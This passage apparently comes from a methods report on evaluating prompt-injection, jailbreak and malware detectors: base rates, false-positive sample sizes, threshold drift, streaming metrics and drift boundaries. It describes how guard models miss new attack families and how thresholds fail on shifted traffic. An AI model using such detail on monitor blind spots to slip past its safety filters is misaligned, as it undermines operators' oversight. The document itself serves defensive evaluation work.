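Attacks make up 47% of the collection that Fomin assembled from public datasets. Accuracy barely changes as precision collapses, and a program that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate in live traffic. The *TESSERACT* studies address this problem by keeping the share of malware in the test set close to its real share. The real share of attacks among prompts may be unknown, so developers should calculate precision for several plausible base rates.

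The 0.002% comes from an intrusion detection example in Axelsson (1999), *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. It imagines a small site with a million log records a day and two break-ins, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusive record would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected that no one would respond to alarms at that rate.

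Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate, more than the detection rate, limits how useful such a system can be. He acknowledged that his frequencies were assumptions, but the conclusion doesn't depend on their being exact. If intrusive records were ten times as common as he assumed, a detector that caught every one of them but had a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would still be wrong in five alarms out of six.

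His argument applies most directly when a person has to read each alarm. If a prompt filter blocks what it flags without review, low precision doesn't waste analysts' time, but the operator has to decide whether refusing 1% of harmless requests is acceptable. Precision matters again if a flag can lead to a suspended account.

The base rate can also make a filter look good. Of the 98,903 prompts that the filter lets through each week, 99.998% are harmless, but the figure would be 99.9% with no filter.

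### Why AUC and F1 are poor guides

AUC does not depend on the class mix, but it gives little weight to the thresholds an operator could use. It averages the detection rate over all false positive rates from 0 to 100%, so the range below 1% can contribute at most 0.01 to the total. A filter that caught nothing at false positive rates below 1% and everything at higher rates would have an AUC of 0.99, but it would be useless to an operator who could tolerate a false positive rate of only 0.5%.

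F1 is calculated at one threshold, but false alarms hardly lower it on a benchmark with many attacks. When attacks make up 47% of the benchmark, raising the prompt filter's false positive rate from 1% to 5% would lower F1 only from 98.4% to 96.2%. In live traffic, the same increase would raise the number of benign prompts flagged each week from 999 to 4,995.

The detection rate at a fixed low false positive rate avoids both problems. *PromptShield* (Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure to compare prompt injection detectors on about 24,000 examples. The benign examples include chatbot conversations and requests that applications send to a language model. The paper tests existing detectors and its own, also called PromptShield, which was trained on different datasets from those in the test.

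| Detector | AUC | Detection rate at 1% false positives | Detection rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 0.874 | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| InjecGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 6.6% |
| Fmops | 0.754 | 13.0% | 2.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| PromptShield, built on DeBERTa (184 million parameters) | 0.976 | 43.2% | 31.5% |
| PromptShield, built on Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 0.998 | 94.8% | 65.3% |

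PromptGuard has a much higher AUC than InjecGuard but catches fewer attacks at a 1% false positive rate. It catches more at 0.1%, but at 0.05% InjecGuard is ahead again, catching 4.3% of attacks to PromptGuard's 1.5%. Even at low false positive rates, the ranking therefore depends on which rate the operator can tolerate. Detectors with nearly equal AUCs can also catch very different shares of attacks. A version of PromptShield built on the language model FLAN-T5-base has an AUC of 0.971, slightly below the DeBERTa version's 0.976, but at a 1% false positive rate it catches 70.7% of attacks, compared with 43.2% for the DeBERTa version.

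Meta, which developed PromptGuard, had reported a detection rate of 71% at 1% false positives on its own test data, far above the 12.8% here. Part of the difference may come from what counts as a detection, since PromptGuard has separate labels for injections and jailbreaks, and Jacob and colleagues used the jailbreak label after talking to its developers. Neither number is an error in itself, because each was measured on a particular set of attacks and benign prompts.

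In the running example's traffic, the best PromptShield model would flag about 95 attacks and 999 benign prompts a week at a 1% false-positive rate. At 0.1%, it would flag about 65 attacks and 100 benign prompts. Precision would rise from about 9% to 40%, but 30 more attacks would get through each week. An operator who saw only an AUC of 0.998 would not know about this tradeoff.

### How many benign examples a test needs

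A false positive rate of 0.1% is hard to measure because false alarms are so rare. The uncertainty depends mainly on how many the test produces. For a true rate p and a 95% margin of error equal to a fraction r of p, the number of benign examples needed is approximately

n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (p × r²).

For p = 0.1%, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| Margin of error | 95% range around 0.1% | Benign examples needed |
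|---|---|---|
| half the rate | 0.05% to 0.15% | about 15,400 |
| a fifth of the rate | 0.08% to 0.12% | about 96,000 |
| a tenth of the rate | 0.09% to 0.11% | about 384,000 |

The prompt filter's test set has 9,000 benign prompts. If developers raised the threshold until the filter flagged only nine of them, they could report a false positive rate of 0.1%, but the 95% Wilson interval would run from 0.05% to 0.19%. In live traffic, that range means 53 to 190 false alarms a week. The Wilson formula assumes independent examples, so a test set with many near-copies would have to be larger to give the same precision.

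Developers who only want to show that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1% need fewer examples. If a filter flags none of 2,995 independent benign prompts, they can rule out a rate of 0.1% or more with 95% confidence, but they can't if it flags even one.

Small tests tend to understate the false-alarm rate. If the true false-alarm rate is 0.1%, a test on 1,000 benign examples has a 37% chance of producing no false alarms. *Improving Zero-Day Malware Testing Methodology Using Statistically Significant Time-Lagged Test Samples* (2016) warns that tests with fewer than 100,000 benign files produce over-optimistic rates when the true rate is between 0.001% and 0.1%. Overestimates and underestimates balance out over many tests, but a typical small test gives a rate that is too low, and developers are more likely to publish low results.

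Recent tests of prompt filters are much smaller than that. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that, of 1,805 benign prompts, Llama Guard wrongly flagged 33 (1.83%), GradSafe three (0.17%) and JBShield one (0.06%). JBShield's result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.31%, and GradSafe's with one from 0.06% to 0.49%. The test clearly shows that Llama Guard flags more of these prompts than the other two do, but it is too small to rank those two or to show that either stays below 0.1%.

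### Benign traffic changes too

A large benign test set gives a precise false positive rate for one population of users, but the rate for another population can be many times higher. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested classifiers that screen prompts and responses for information about chemical weapons. Their false positive rate was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 26.05% on much more advanced chemistry questions from GPQA.

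On ordinary chatbot traffic, the classifiers raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. On 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats, they blocked 3.4% on top of the 3.6% that the guarded model refused by itself. Sharma and colleagues attribute the high GPQA rate to the classifiers' limited understanding of technical content. In their experiments, larger classifiers generally produced fewer false positives on such questions for the same robustness. For now, a service used mainly by research chemists should expect a rate much closer to 26% than to 0.38%.

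The overall false positive rate is an average over kinds of benign traffic, weighted by how common each kind is. It can therefore rise when the mix changes, even if the filter and its rate for each group stay the same. Suppose the prompt filter flags 1% of ordinary benign prompts and 26% of benign prompts from chemists. If chemists grow from almost none to 4% of benign traffic, the overall rate doubles to 2%. The filter then flags 1,998 benign prompts a week, just over half of them from chemists, and precision falls from 8.9% to 4.7%.

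Tests of guard models, which are language models trained to screen prompts or responses, show similar variation. Llama Guard 4 flagged 0.1% of the benign prompts in *GuardrailAgent* (2026). *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) used NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of injections. Llama Guard 4 flagged none of the prompts with one such word and 2.65% of those with three, while another guard model, Granite, flagged 1.77% and 10.62%. NotInject has only 113 prompts in each group, so 2.65% is three prompts.

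The ShieldGemma models flagged nothing in NotInject. But *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models on prompts, reasoning traces and final responses, and found that the ShieldGemma series was among those that block large amounts of safe content. Both results may be right, because suspicious vocabulary is only one cause of false alarms. Another is that guard models and benchmarks use different definitions of harm. A developer who tested ShieldGemma only on NotInject would have concluded that false positives were not a problem.

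### Carrying a threshold over to new data

Operators usually set a threshold by scoring a collection of benign prompts. For a target false positive rate of 1%, they choose the score that only 1% of those prompts exceed. This threshold gives a rate close to 1% on further prompts from the same distribution, but the rate can change when benign traffic shifts.

A change in benign traffic can cause a larger relative increase in false positives when the target rate is low. The total variation bound from the first section also applies to benign traffic alone, so replacing 1% of it can raise the false positive rate by up to one percentage point. This would raise a rate of 5% to at most 6%, but it could raise a rate of 0.1% to 1.1%, eleven times the operator's target.

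In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured how well thresholds carry over to new data for jailbreak detectors that use a language model's internal signals. They set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and applied them to prompts from real users. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's internal representations with those of known benign and malicious prompts. With Llama-2, it flagged 23.6% of benign prompts in ToxicChat and 20.0% in WildChat. With three other language models, it flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of benign prompts in ToxicChat.

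With 200 calibration prompts, sampling error alone would normally leave the false positive rate between about 2% and 8%, so most of the excess must come from the difference between Dolly's prompts and those of real users. That difference also inflates the detection rate. With the Dolly threshold, MTK on Llama-2 caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across twelve jailbreak families, but it also blocked nearly a quarter of ToxicChat's harmless prompts. When Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on real-user prompts instead, they controlled false positives better, but the detectors missed a large share of the attacks in some jailbreak families, in some cases despite a high AUC.

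The problem also affects email filters. *CyberCane* (2026) describes phishing filters whose thresholds were set for a 1% false-alarm rate on two established email collections. On a 2025 collection, three conventional filters flagged between 20% and 23% of legitimate mail. A stricter threshold that allowed no false alarms on the calibration data still produced a false-alarm rate of at least 8.9% on the new collection. Within a single collection, every filter stayed near its target. The new collection differed in both source and date, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two.

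Even two kinds of traffic on the same service can need different thresholds. Jacob and colleagues trained one version of PromptShield without chatbot conversations and chose a threshold that gave a false positive rate of 0.05% on requests from applications. The same threshold gave a rate of 0.32% on conversations. The version trained on both kinds of traffic had a rate of 0.06% on conversations. Both versions had an AUC of 0.998.

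Sometimes the defender causes the shift. After a developer updates the language model whose activations a probe uses, the probe may score the same prompts differently. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) proposes resetting the threshold to match the probe's old decisions on benign inputs. This restores the promised rate only if those inputs come from the population used to validate the threshold, and the paper recommends a new check after every update.

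Setting the threshold on recent benign traffic can restore the false positive rate, but the detection rate may still have changed because the attacks are different. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, set thresholds for three released injection detectors at 1% false positives on one benign dataset, then kept them fixed for other types of attack. The miss rate ranged from 1% to 97%. The missed attacks had average scores of 0.01 or less, so a slightly lower threshold would have caught few of them.

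Biswas also shows that calibration error, which measures how far a classifier's scores are from the actual frequency of attacks, can hide these misses. For one detector and one type of attack, the error was 0.062 over all inputs but 0.907 over attacks alone. Only 60 of the 838 inputs were attacks, so even large errors on them had little effect on the overall figure. The effect would be even smaller if attacks were rarer.

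### Thresholds tuned on the test data

If researchers choose the threshold on the test set, their results won't show the problem of threshold transfer. They plot the detection rate against the false positive rate for the test examples and read off the detection rate at 1% false positives, so the false positive rate is 1% by construction. An operator has to choose the threshold before the traffic arrives and will get a different false positive rate.

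*Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021) describes choosing the threshold on the test data as accepted practice in malware detection, and finds that it can make the reported detection rate wrong by more than 30% in relative terms. The error is largest when the target false positive rate is very low, because a few benign files then determine the threshold. In a sound test, researchers choose the threshold on validation data, apply it unchanged to the test data, and report the resulting detection and false positive rates.

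Jacob and colleagues chose their thresholds on the test data, and say that in retrospect they should have used the validation data. They treated every detector the same way, so the comparison between detectors remains informative. But the 94.8% is what PromptShield can achieve when someone already knows the right threshold for the new data. An operator who set the threshold on the training collections could have had more false alarms or fewer detections.

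### What to report

Developers should fix a threshold for each target false positive rate before the test, and report which benign data they used and when they collected it. Targets of 1% and 0.1% make studies comparable, but an operator may need their own target. For example, if staff can review 200 flagged prompts a week and the filter would catch about 98 attacks, that leaves room for about 102 false alarms among 99,900 benign prompts, a rate of about 0.1%. The filter would probably catch fewer attacks at the stricter threshold this target requires, so developers have to measure the detection rate there too.

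The main results at each threshold are the filter's actual false positive rate on benign traffic like the operator's and its detection rate for each attack family. Tehabsim and colleagues recommend this pair as the primary measure, with AUC as a supplement. They found that changing a detector's reference examples to improve detection of one family could reduce detection of others, which an average over families can hide. Results on benign traffic should also be broken down by type, for instance into conversations, application requests and technical questions. Each rate should come with its counts and a confidence interval, because "0.1%" may mean one prompt in 1,000 or 100 in 100,000.

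Developers should report precision only with the base rate they assumed. For the prompt filter, they could write that at one attack per thousand prompts, a threshold with a 1% false positive rate would produce about 1,100 flags a week, of which 98 would be attacks. A reader who expects ten times as many attacks can then recalculate precision as 49.7%.

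## Scoring a classifier along an ordered stream

Once developers have fixed a threshold and put the test data in date order, the test produces a series of right and wrong verdicts, which they still have to summarize as a number or a curve. They could report the prompt filter's detection rate as 98% for the last week, 90.75% for all twelve weeks or 69% for the worst week.

### Four ways to keep score

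The loss L_i is 1 if the classifier's verdict on example i is wrong and 0 if it is right. The average loss over the attack examples is the miss rate.

In periodic holdout evaluation, developers set aside M labelled examples and run the current classifier on them at regular intervals, say every Monday. The error at time t is

H_t = (1/M) × [sum of the classifier's losses on the M examples].

Each score is calculated separately, so earlier failures don't affect later scores. But if nobody refreshes the holdout set, the scores reflect only changes in the classifier, because the examples stay the same. The prompt filter would score 98% on its original test set every Monday, including in weeks 7 to 9.

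Prequential evaluation, short for "predictive sequential", uses the stream itself as the test. The classifier gives its verdict on each example before it may learn from that example, and the verdict counts toward the score. The simplest version averages over the whole past:

P_i = (L_1 + L_2 + … + L_i) / i.

The running detection rate gives every verdict the same weight, however old, so a long good record hides a new failure. If the prompt filter had already run for a year at 98% when the new family arrived, three weeks at 69% would have lowered the rate only to 96.4%.

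Haug et al. (2022), in *Standardized Evaluation of Machine Learning Methods for Evolving Data Streams*, describe prequential evaluation as the most common strategy in practice, but add that it gives lower scores than a holdout test because it counts the mistakes a classifier makes before it has learned much. *Adaptation Strategies for Automated Machine Learning on Evolving Data* (2020) avoids this effect by testing and then training on chunks of data instead of single examples. Developers who train a filter before deployment have less reason to excuse its early mistakes, because real users were exposed to them.

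The other two methods discount the past. A sliding window averages only the latest w losses:

W_i = (L_(i−w+1) + … + L_i) / w.

An example has full weight until it leaves the window and none afterward. With a fading factor a, a number slightly below 1, the weight shrinks at every step instead. Starting from S_0 = B_0 = 0, developers compute

S_i = L_i + a × S_(i−1) and B_i = 1 + a × B_(i−1),

and the error is S_i/B_i. The first sum holds the faded losses and the second holds the faded count of examples. An example that is d steps old has weight a^d. With a = 0.99, the last 69 examples carry half the total weight. Unlike the window, this method doesn't require storing old results.

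Prati and Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, distinguish the memory horizon from the effective sample size. The memory horizon, 1/(1 − a), is the total weight that B_i approaches. The effective sample size, (1 + a)/(1 − a), determines the variance of the estimate if the examples are independent. For a = 0.99, the memory horizon is 100 examples and the effective sample size is 199. A larger a gives a steadier curve that responds more slowly to change.

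The table shows each method applied to the prompt filter's attacks. The window covers 200 attacks, or two weeks, and the fading factor is 0.99 per attack.

| End of week | That week alone | Whole past | Last 200 attacks | Fading factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| 7 | 69% | 93.9% | 83.5% | 79.6% |
| 8 | 69% | 90.8% | 69% | 72.9% |
| 9 | 69% | 88.3% | 69% | 70.4% |
| 10 | 98% | 89.3% | 83.5% | 87.9% |
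| 11 | 98% | 90.1% | 98% | 94.3% |
| 12 | 98% | 90.8% | 98% | 96.6% |

The filter's average score over all past weeks is better in week 7, when it misses nearly a third of attacks, than in week 10, after its developers have repaired it. The window's score is also misleading in those two weeks, because the window includes results from before and after a change, but in other weeks it is close to the filter's current performance.

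### Short windows and rare attacks

A window of 200 attacks is very different from a window of 200 prompts. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, most windows of 200 prompts contain no attack at all, and the detection rate is 0/0. Prati and Faria give the probability of an empty window. When attacks arrive independently and make up a share p of the stream, a window of w examples contains none of them with probability

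(1 − p)^w.

If a fraction p = 0.001 of prompts are attacks, a window of w = 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of containing none. Keeping that chance below 1% takes a window of about 4,600 prompts, which would still contain fewer than five attacks on average.

If a window contains no attacks, its detection rate is 0/0, which software libraries often replace with 0 or 1 by default. The rate on a dashboard can therefore drop to zero because nobody attacked. The dashboard should instead show "no attacks in this window", and show every other rate with the number of attacks used to calculate it.

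Attacks that come in bursts leave even more windows without an attack. In a simulation by Prati and Faria, two rare classes each made up about 8% of the stream but arrived in bursts. The formula for independent arrivals predicts that less than 1% of 60-example windows would lack a given class, but 57.6% did. An attacker who sends many variants of a prompt in one evening produces this kind of stream. Developers can avoid the problem by defining the window as a fixed number of attacks, but when attacks are rare, such a window reaches far into the past.

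### Area under time

Researchers who compare classifiers over months or years usually want one number for the whole test. The *TESSERACT* studies proposed Area Under Time (AUT) for this purpose. Researchers divide the test period into N equal slots, such as months, and compute a measure P separately in each slot. They then join the N points with straight lines and take the area underneath, scaled so that a perfect classifier gets 1:

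AUT(P, N) = 1/(N − 1) × [sum over k from 1 to N − 1 of (P_k + P_(k+1))/2].

The expression inside the sum is the trapezoidal rule, which averages the heights of neighbouring points. P can be any measure between 0 and 1. For the prompt filter's weekly detection rates, the AUT is 0.90, slightly below the pooled 90.75%, because the rule gives the first and last weeks only half weight. If the three bad weeks had come at the end, the pooled rate would have been the same but the AUT would have risen to 0.91. A reader could not learn from either number that the filter had spent three weeks at 69%.

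The Android malware classifiers Drebin and DeepDrebin provide a larger example. Kan and colleagues, who trained both only on apps from 2014, found an AUT of F1 over the 48 test months of 0.50 for Drebin and 0.49 for DeepDrebin. The yearly values differ much more:

| Test period | Drebin | DeepDrebin |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 2016 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2017 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 2018 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
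| All four years | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Measured over three-month periods, Drebin's AUT fell from 0.75 in the first period to 0.14 in the last. It had recovered to 0.55 in the second-to-last period, so a test that stopped three months earlier would have missed the final drop.

Which classifier scores higher can also depend on the length of the test. Over the first 24 months, DeepDrebin led by 0.64 to 0.61. The original *TESSERACT* study covered about the same length of time and found deep learning more robust. With two more years of data, Kan and colleagues withdrew that claim. They acknowledge that AUT can hide what happens in a particular period, and recommend also computing it over shorter periods.

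F1 also averages, combining the detection rate and precision into one number. Drebin's AUT over 48 months was 0.39 for the detection rate and 0.75 for precision, and DeepDrebin's was 0.40 and 0.65. Both classifiers therefore missed roughly 60% of malware, but DeepDrebin raised more false alarms. For a security product, reporting the AUT of the detection rate at a fixed threshold alongside the AUT of the false positive rate would be more useful than reporting the AUT of F1.

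AUT weights every slot equally, so a month with few examples can have a disproportionate effect. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from a widely used dataset that has only 75 apps for December 2016 but thousands for most months. Leaving out that month raised one classifier's average AUT from 0.46 to 0.49.

### The choice of training year

The result of a time-ordered test also depends on where researchers split the data. Chow and colleagues use the term "temporal luck" for a split that overstates a classifier's performance because the training period was unusually informative or because little changed afterward. To measure the effect, they trained five Android malware classifiers on each year from 2014 to 2017 and tested each version on the following year. The table gives the AUT of F1 for four of them on the Transcendent dataset. MalScan classifies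 apps by the structure of their function calls, and RAMDA uses a neural network that focuses on sensitive functions and permissions.

| Classifier | Test on 2015 | Test on 2016 | Test on 2017 | Test on 2018 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| MalScan | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
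| RAMDA | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.11 |

MalScan was the worst of the four in 2015 and 2016, but a researcher who tested only on 2018 would conclude that it was the best. The last two columns give the paper's proposed summary, the Average Area Under Time (A-AUT), which is the mean and standard deviation of the AUT across successive training years.

Kan and colleagues seem to have used the same apps. The number of apps and the years match, and when trained on 2014 apps and tested on 2015 apps, Drebin scored 0.72 in one study and 0.71 in the other. Comparing the studies helps explain the long decline, because Drebin scored 0.39 on 2018 apps when trained on 2014 data and 0.80 when trained on 2017 data. Most of the low score therefore came from the age of the training data, not from the 2018 apps being especially hard to classify.

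The A-AUT reduces the effect of luck on a comparison, but four years are too few to rank two classifiers with close scores. Drebin's average lead over DeepDrebin is 0.02, and the standard error of that lead across the four years is also about 0.02. On a second dataset, APIGraph, DeepDrebin scored higher, with 0.90 to Drebin's 0.88. Both scores are far higher than on Transcendent, so the choice of dataset mattered more than the choice of year. APIGraph takes most of its malware from a different source than its benign apps, which may make the two classes easier to distinguish.

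Few researchers check whether a classifier scored well because of a lucky temporal split. Chow and colleagues surveyed 42 Android malware datasets and found that researchers had evaluated only seven on different temporal splits.

### Which date puts the examples in order

The order of the stream can be uncertain because one file may have several dates. An Android app has a build date, an upload date for each market, and the date a service such as VirusTotal first received it. Attackers can alter the build date, and Android's development tools have removed it by default since 2016. Old malware also reappears, and if researchers sort by build date, a 2014 sample that criminals upload again in 2018 counts as an attack from 2014, although a deployed classifier would have to classify it in 2018.

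For apps from 2021 to 2023, Chow and colleagues compared Google Play upload dates with two possible substitutes. The dates of first submission to VirusTotal matched poorly in all three years. The dates AndroZoo's crawler found the apps came closer, but the match varied a lot from year to year. They recommend upload dates for modeling a market. For prompts, the equivalent is the time a service received them, but public collections often record only the date the whole set was published.

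### When the last label predicts the next

Neighbouring examples in a stream often resemble each other, which statisticians call autocorrelation or temporal dependence. A classifier that updates along the stream can therefore score well even if it has mostly learned that the next example will be like the last one.

The best-known case is the Electricity dataset, a popular benchmark for classifiers that adapt to drift. It contains 45,312 half-hourly records from the New South Wales electricity market, and the task is to predict whether the price is up or down relative to its average over the previous 24 hours. "Down" is correct 58% of the time. Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, tested a rule that ignores the input data and repeats the previous label. If the labels were independent, this no-change rule would be right 51% of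 the time (0.58² + 0.42²). It was right 85.3% of the time, because prices stay up or down for long stretches.

*Pitfalls in Benchmarking Data Stream Classification and How to Avoid Them* (Bifet, Read and colleagues, 2013) lists 16 published results on this dataset. Only six beat the no-change rule, and the best of those came from a test on part of the data.

Žliobaitė also showed that accuracy on such a stream isn't enough to tell whether a drift detector works. She considered a classifier that predicts the most common label since its last restart, and restarts after random alarms that contain no information about drift. With no alarms, it is right 58% of the time. Its accuracy rises as the alarms become more frequent, and is 27 points higher when it restarts after every example, which makes it the no-change rule.

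Researchers still use the benchmark. *Sequential Regression Learning with Randomized Algorithms* (2025) reports an error rate that settles around 0.146 and suggests that its model's ability to adapt may explain why the error curve shows no abrupt drifts. That error rate is about 85.4% accuracy, almost exactly what the no-change rule achieves. In *AIBL* (2026), each method predicts a label, receives the correct label and updates before the next record, the setting where repeating the last label works best.

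To account for this, Bifet and colleagues adapted Cohen's kappa, a statistic that rescales accuracy so that chance performance scores 0 and perfection scores 1. Their version, the temporal kappa, puts the no-change rule at 0:

κ⁺ = (p₀ − p′) / (1 − p′),

where p₀ is the classifier's prequential accuracy and p′ is the accuracy of the no-change rule on the same stream. The best classifier that Žliobaitė ran on the whole Electricity dataset was right 88.6% of the time. Its temporal kappa is (0.886 − 0.853)/(1 − 0.853), or 0.22. A well-known drift-detection method with 82.7% accuracy gets −0.18, so it did worse than repeating the last label.

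This problem also occurs in security data. The KDD99 intrusion detection dataset contains long runs of attacks. Bifet and colleagues found that the no-change rule was right 99% of the time on the dataset's three largest classes, so 99% accuracy on such a stream is not evidence that a detector recognises intrusions.

The strength of the dependence varies with the source of the data. Žliobaitė, Bifet and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation methods and decision theory for classification of streaming data*, expect it to be strong in readings from sensors and cameras, and weaker where each record comes from a different person, as with visitors to a website. A chatbot's benign traffic is probably closer to the second kind, but its attacks may be more strongly dependent, since one attacker can send dozens of variants in a row.

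Suppose the prompt filter's 100 weekly attacks came in ten unbroken runs of ten. A rule that flags a prompt whenever the previous one was an attack would catch 90 of them. It would also flag the benign prompt after each run, which gives a false positive rate of 0.01%. Despite these excellent scores, the rule misses the first attack of every run. It also needs the true label of each prompt before the next one arrives, whereas real labels may take weeks.

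A frozen filter that classifies each prompt separately can't benefit from such runs. The comparison matters for filters that learn continuously or use a user's recent history, and developers should report how often these filters catch the first attack in a run.

Temporal kappa is a poor choice when attacks are rare because it is based on accuracy. If attacks arrived independently in the prompt filter's traffic, the no-change rule would be right 99.8% of the time. The filter is right only 99.0% of the time because it flags 1% of benign prompts, so its temporal kappa would be about −4. Yet the filter catches 98% of attacks, while the no-change rule would catch almost none. In this case, developers should compare the two by detection rate and false positive rate.

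### Intervals from blocks of time

Autocorrelation also makes the Wilson interval too narrow, even for a frozen filter. Attacks from the same week that succeed or fail together have the same effect on the interval as near-copies of one template.

Prati and Faria derive how much the variance of the fading estimate grows. If ρ_d is the correlation between losses d steps apart, the variance under independence has to be multiplied by

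1 + 2 × (aρ₁ + a²ρ₂ + a³ρ₃ + …).

Prati and Faria checked this for a fixed classifier with a = 0.98. On the Electricity data, the variance was 9.0 times the value for independent examples, close to the formula's 8.8. This reduced the effective sample size from 99 to 11, so an accurate interval would be three times as wide. Part of the increase may reflect real drift, which they removed only approximately. On a dataset of flight delays, the formula gives a factor of only 1.04.

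Block resampling is a practical way to get an interval that allows for this. Developers cut the stream into consecutive blocks of time, long enough that the results in one block do little to predict those in the next. They draw blocks at random with replacement until they have a stream of the original length, then compute the detection rate on it. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results forms the interval. For a classifier that learned along the way, they resample its recorded verdicts instead of running it again, because a reshuffled stream would let it learn from later attacks before judging earlier ones. To compare two classifiers, they draw the same blocks for both.

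The choice of unit makes a large difference for the prompt filter's overall detection rate of 90.75%. The last two rows use the expected weekly counts.

| Unit | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Single attacks (Wilson) | 89.0% to 92.3% |
| Blocks of one week | 83.5% to 98% |
| Blocks of three weeks | 76% to 98% |

One-week blocks are too short here because the three bad weeks were consecutive and had the same cause. Three-week blocks keep those weeks together, but there are only four such blocks, so the interval they give is also very rough. The stream contains only one new attack family, so the developers have a single example of how the filter copes with one. Labeling more prompts from the stream or resampling it can't add a second example.

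### Several start dates and orderings

Developers with enough history can get more cases of that kind by using more start dates. They train on one period, test on the next, then move both forward and repeat. Suppose the prompt filter's developers do this with three-week periods, and each version catches 98% of the families in its training data. The versions trained on weeks 1 to 3 and weeks 7 to 9 both score 98% on the following three weeks, but the version trained on weeks 4 to 6 scores only 69%. A team that tried just one of these start dates, picked at random, would have a two in three chance of missing the failure. A team that tried all three can report the mean of 88.3%, the standard deviation of 13.7 points and the lowest score, 69%.

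Testing from several start dates matters most when developers claim that one classifier is better than another, or when a test covers only a few changes. It matters less for a claim about a fixed period, such as how many attacks a deployed filter caught last quarter.

The order of examples within the test period affects a frozen filter's curve but not its total. A filter that updates along the stream can give different verdicts on the same prompts if their order changes. If the timestamps are exact, developers should keep the real order. If the timestamps show only the day or month, developers can run the test under several random orders within each day or month and report the spread of results. Shuffling across longer periods would let the filter learn from later examples before being tested on earlier ones, which the time-ordered test was meant to prevent.

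Researchers who build an artificial stream by joining several attack collections choose the order themselves. A filter trained on one attack family may detect the next one easily but do much worse when the order is reversed. Researchers should therefore test several orders and report the worst result along with the average.

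## Reporting results around a distribution boundary

Testing from several start dates can show that a classifier sometimes fails, but an operator also needs to know how far the detection rate fell, on which attacks and for how long. An average over recent weeks doesn't show this. The prompt filter caught 501 of 600 attacks (83.5%) in the six weeks ending with week 9, but its detection rate fell from 98% in the first three weeks to 69% in the last three.

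The start of week 7 is a distribution boundary, the point in a stream where the distribution changes. A useful report states where the boundary lies and gives separate results for the data before and after it.

### Fixing the boundary in advance

Developers who choose the boundary after seeing the results can hide a failure. Suppose they define "before" as the nine weeks up to the retraining in week 10. The filter caught 795 of 900 attacks in that period and 98% afterward, so they could truthfully report that detection improved from 88.3% to 98%, and readers would not learn that it had been 69% for three of the nine weeks.

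Evaluators can address this by writing down a rule for the boundary before they look at the results. For a new attack family, the boundary could be the start of the week in which the first confirmed member arrived. Analysts may not recognise the family until weeks later, but they can still apply the rule if the service has kept its timestamps. For other changes, the rule can use a dated event, such as a new product feature, a revised usage policy or an update to the underlying language model.

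A drop in the filter's detection rate is a poor rule for locating a distribution boundary. Developers using it would find boundaries only where the filter failed, and the report would omit new families that the filter handled well.

Analysts also need to sort attacks into families without looking at the filter's verdicts. If they defined the new family using only the attacks that got through, its detection rate would be 0% by construction.

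### Results before, during and after

The table reports the filter's results assuming that the operator eventually learns which prompts were attacks. "During" covers the weeks from the boundary to the retraining. The ranges in brackets are 95% Wilson intervals.

| | Before (weeks 1–6) | During (weeks 7–9) | After (weeks 10–12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks caught | 588 of 600: 98% (96.5–98.9%) | 207 of 300: 69% (63.6–74.0%) | 294 of 300: 98% (95.7–99.1%) |
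| Old families caught | 588 of 600: 98% (96.5–98.9%) | 147 of 150: 98% (94.3–99.3%) | 147 of 150: 98% (94.3–99.3%) |
| New family caught | none sent | 60 of 150: 40% (32.5–48.0%) | 147 of 150: 98% (94.3–99.3%) |
| Attacks missed | 12 | 93 | 6 |
| Benign prompts flagged per week | 999 (1%) | 999 (1%) | 999 (1%) |

The rows for old and new families show that the filter still caught old attacks as well as before. The overall 69% depends on how many attackers had adopted the new method. If the new family had made up 20% of attacks, the overall rate would have been 86.4%, and at 90% it would have been 45.8%, even though the filter would have caught 40% of the new family in both cases. In the last column, the same split would show whether retraining had made the filter worse at catching old attacks.

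The last row matters because a developer can raise the detection rate by lowering the threshold. If the filter had flagged 3% of benign prompts after week 9, its return to 98% detection would be much less impressive.

Aguiar and Cano (2023), in *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams*, classify drift by how many classes it affects and whether it changes all or only part of each affected class. In their terms, the drift in week 7 is single-class and local, because the attack class keeps its old members and gains new ones elsewhere. They warn that local drift can be very subtle and still reduce accuracy in one region of the data. The new family accounts for only 50 of the filter's 100,000 weekly prompts.

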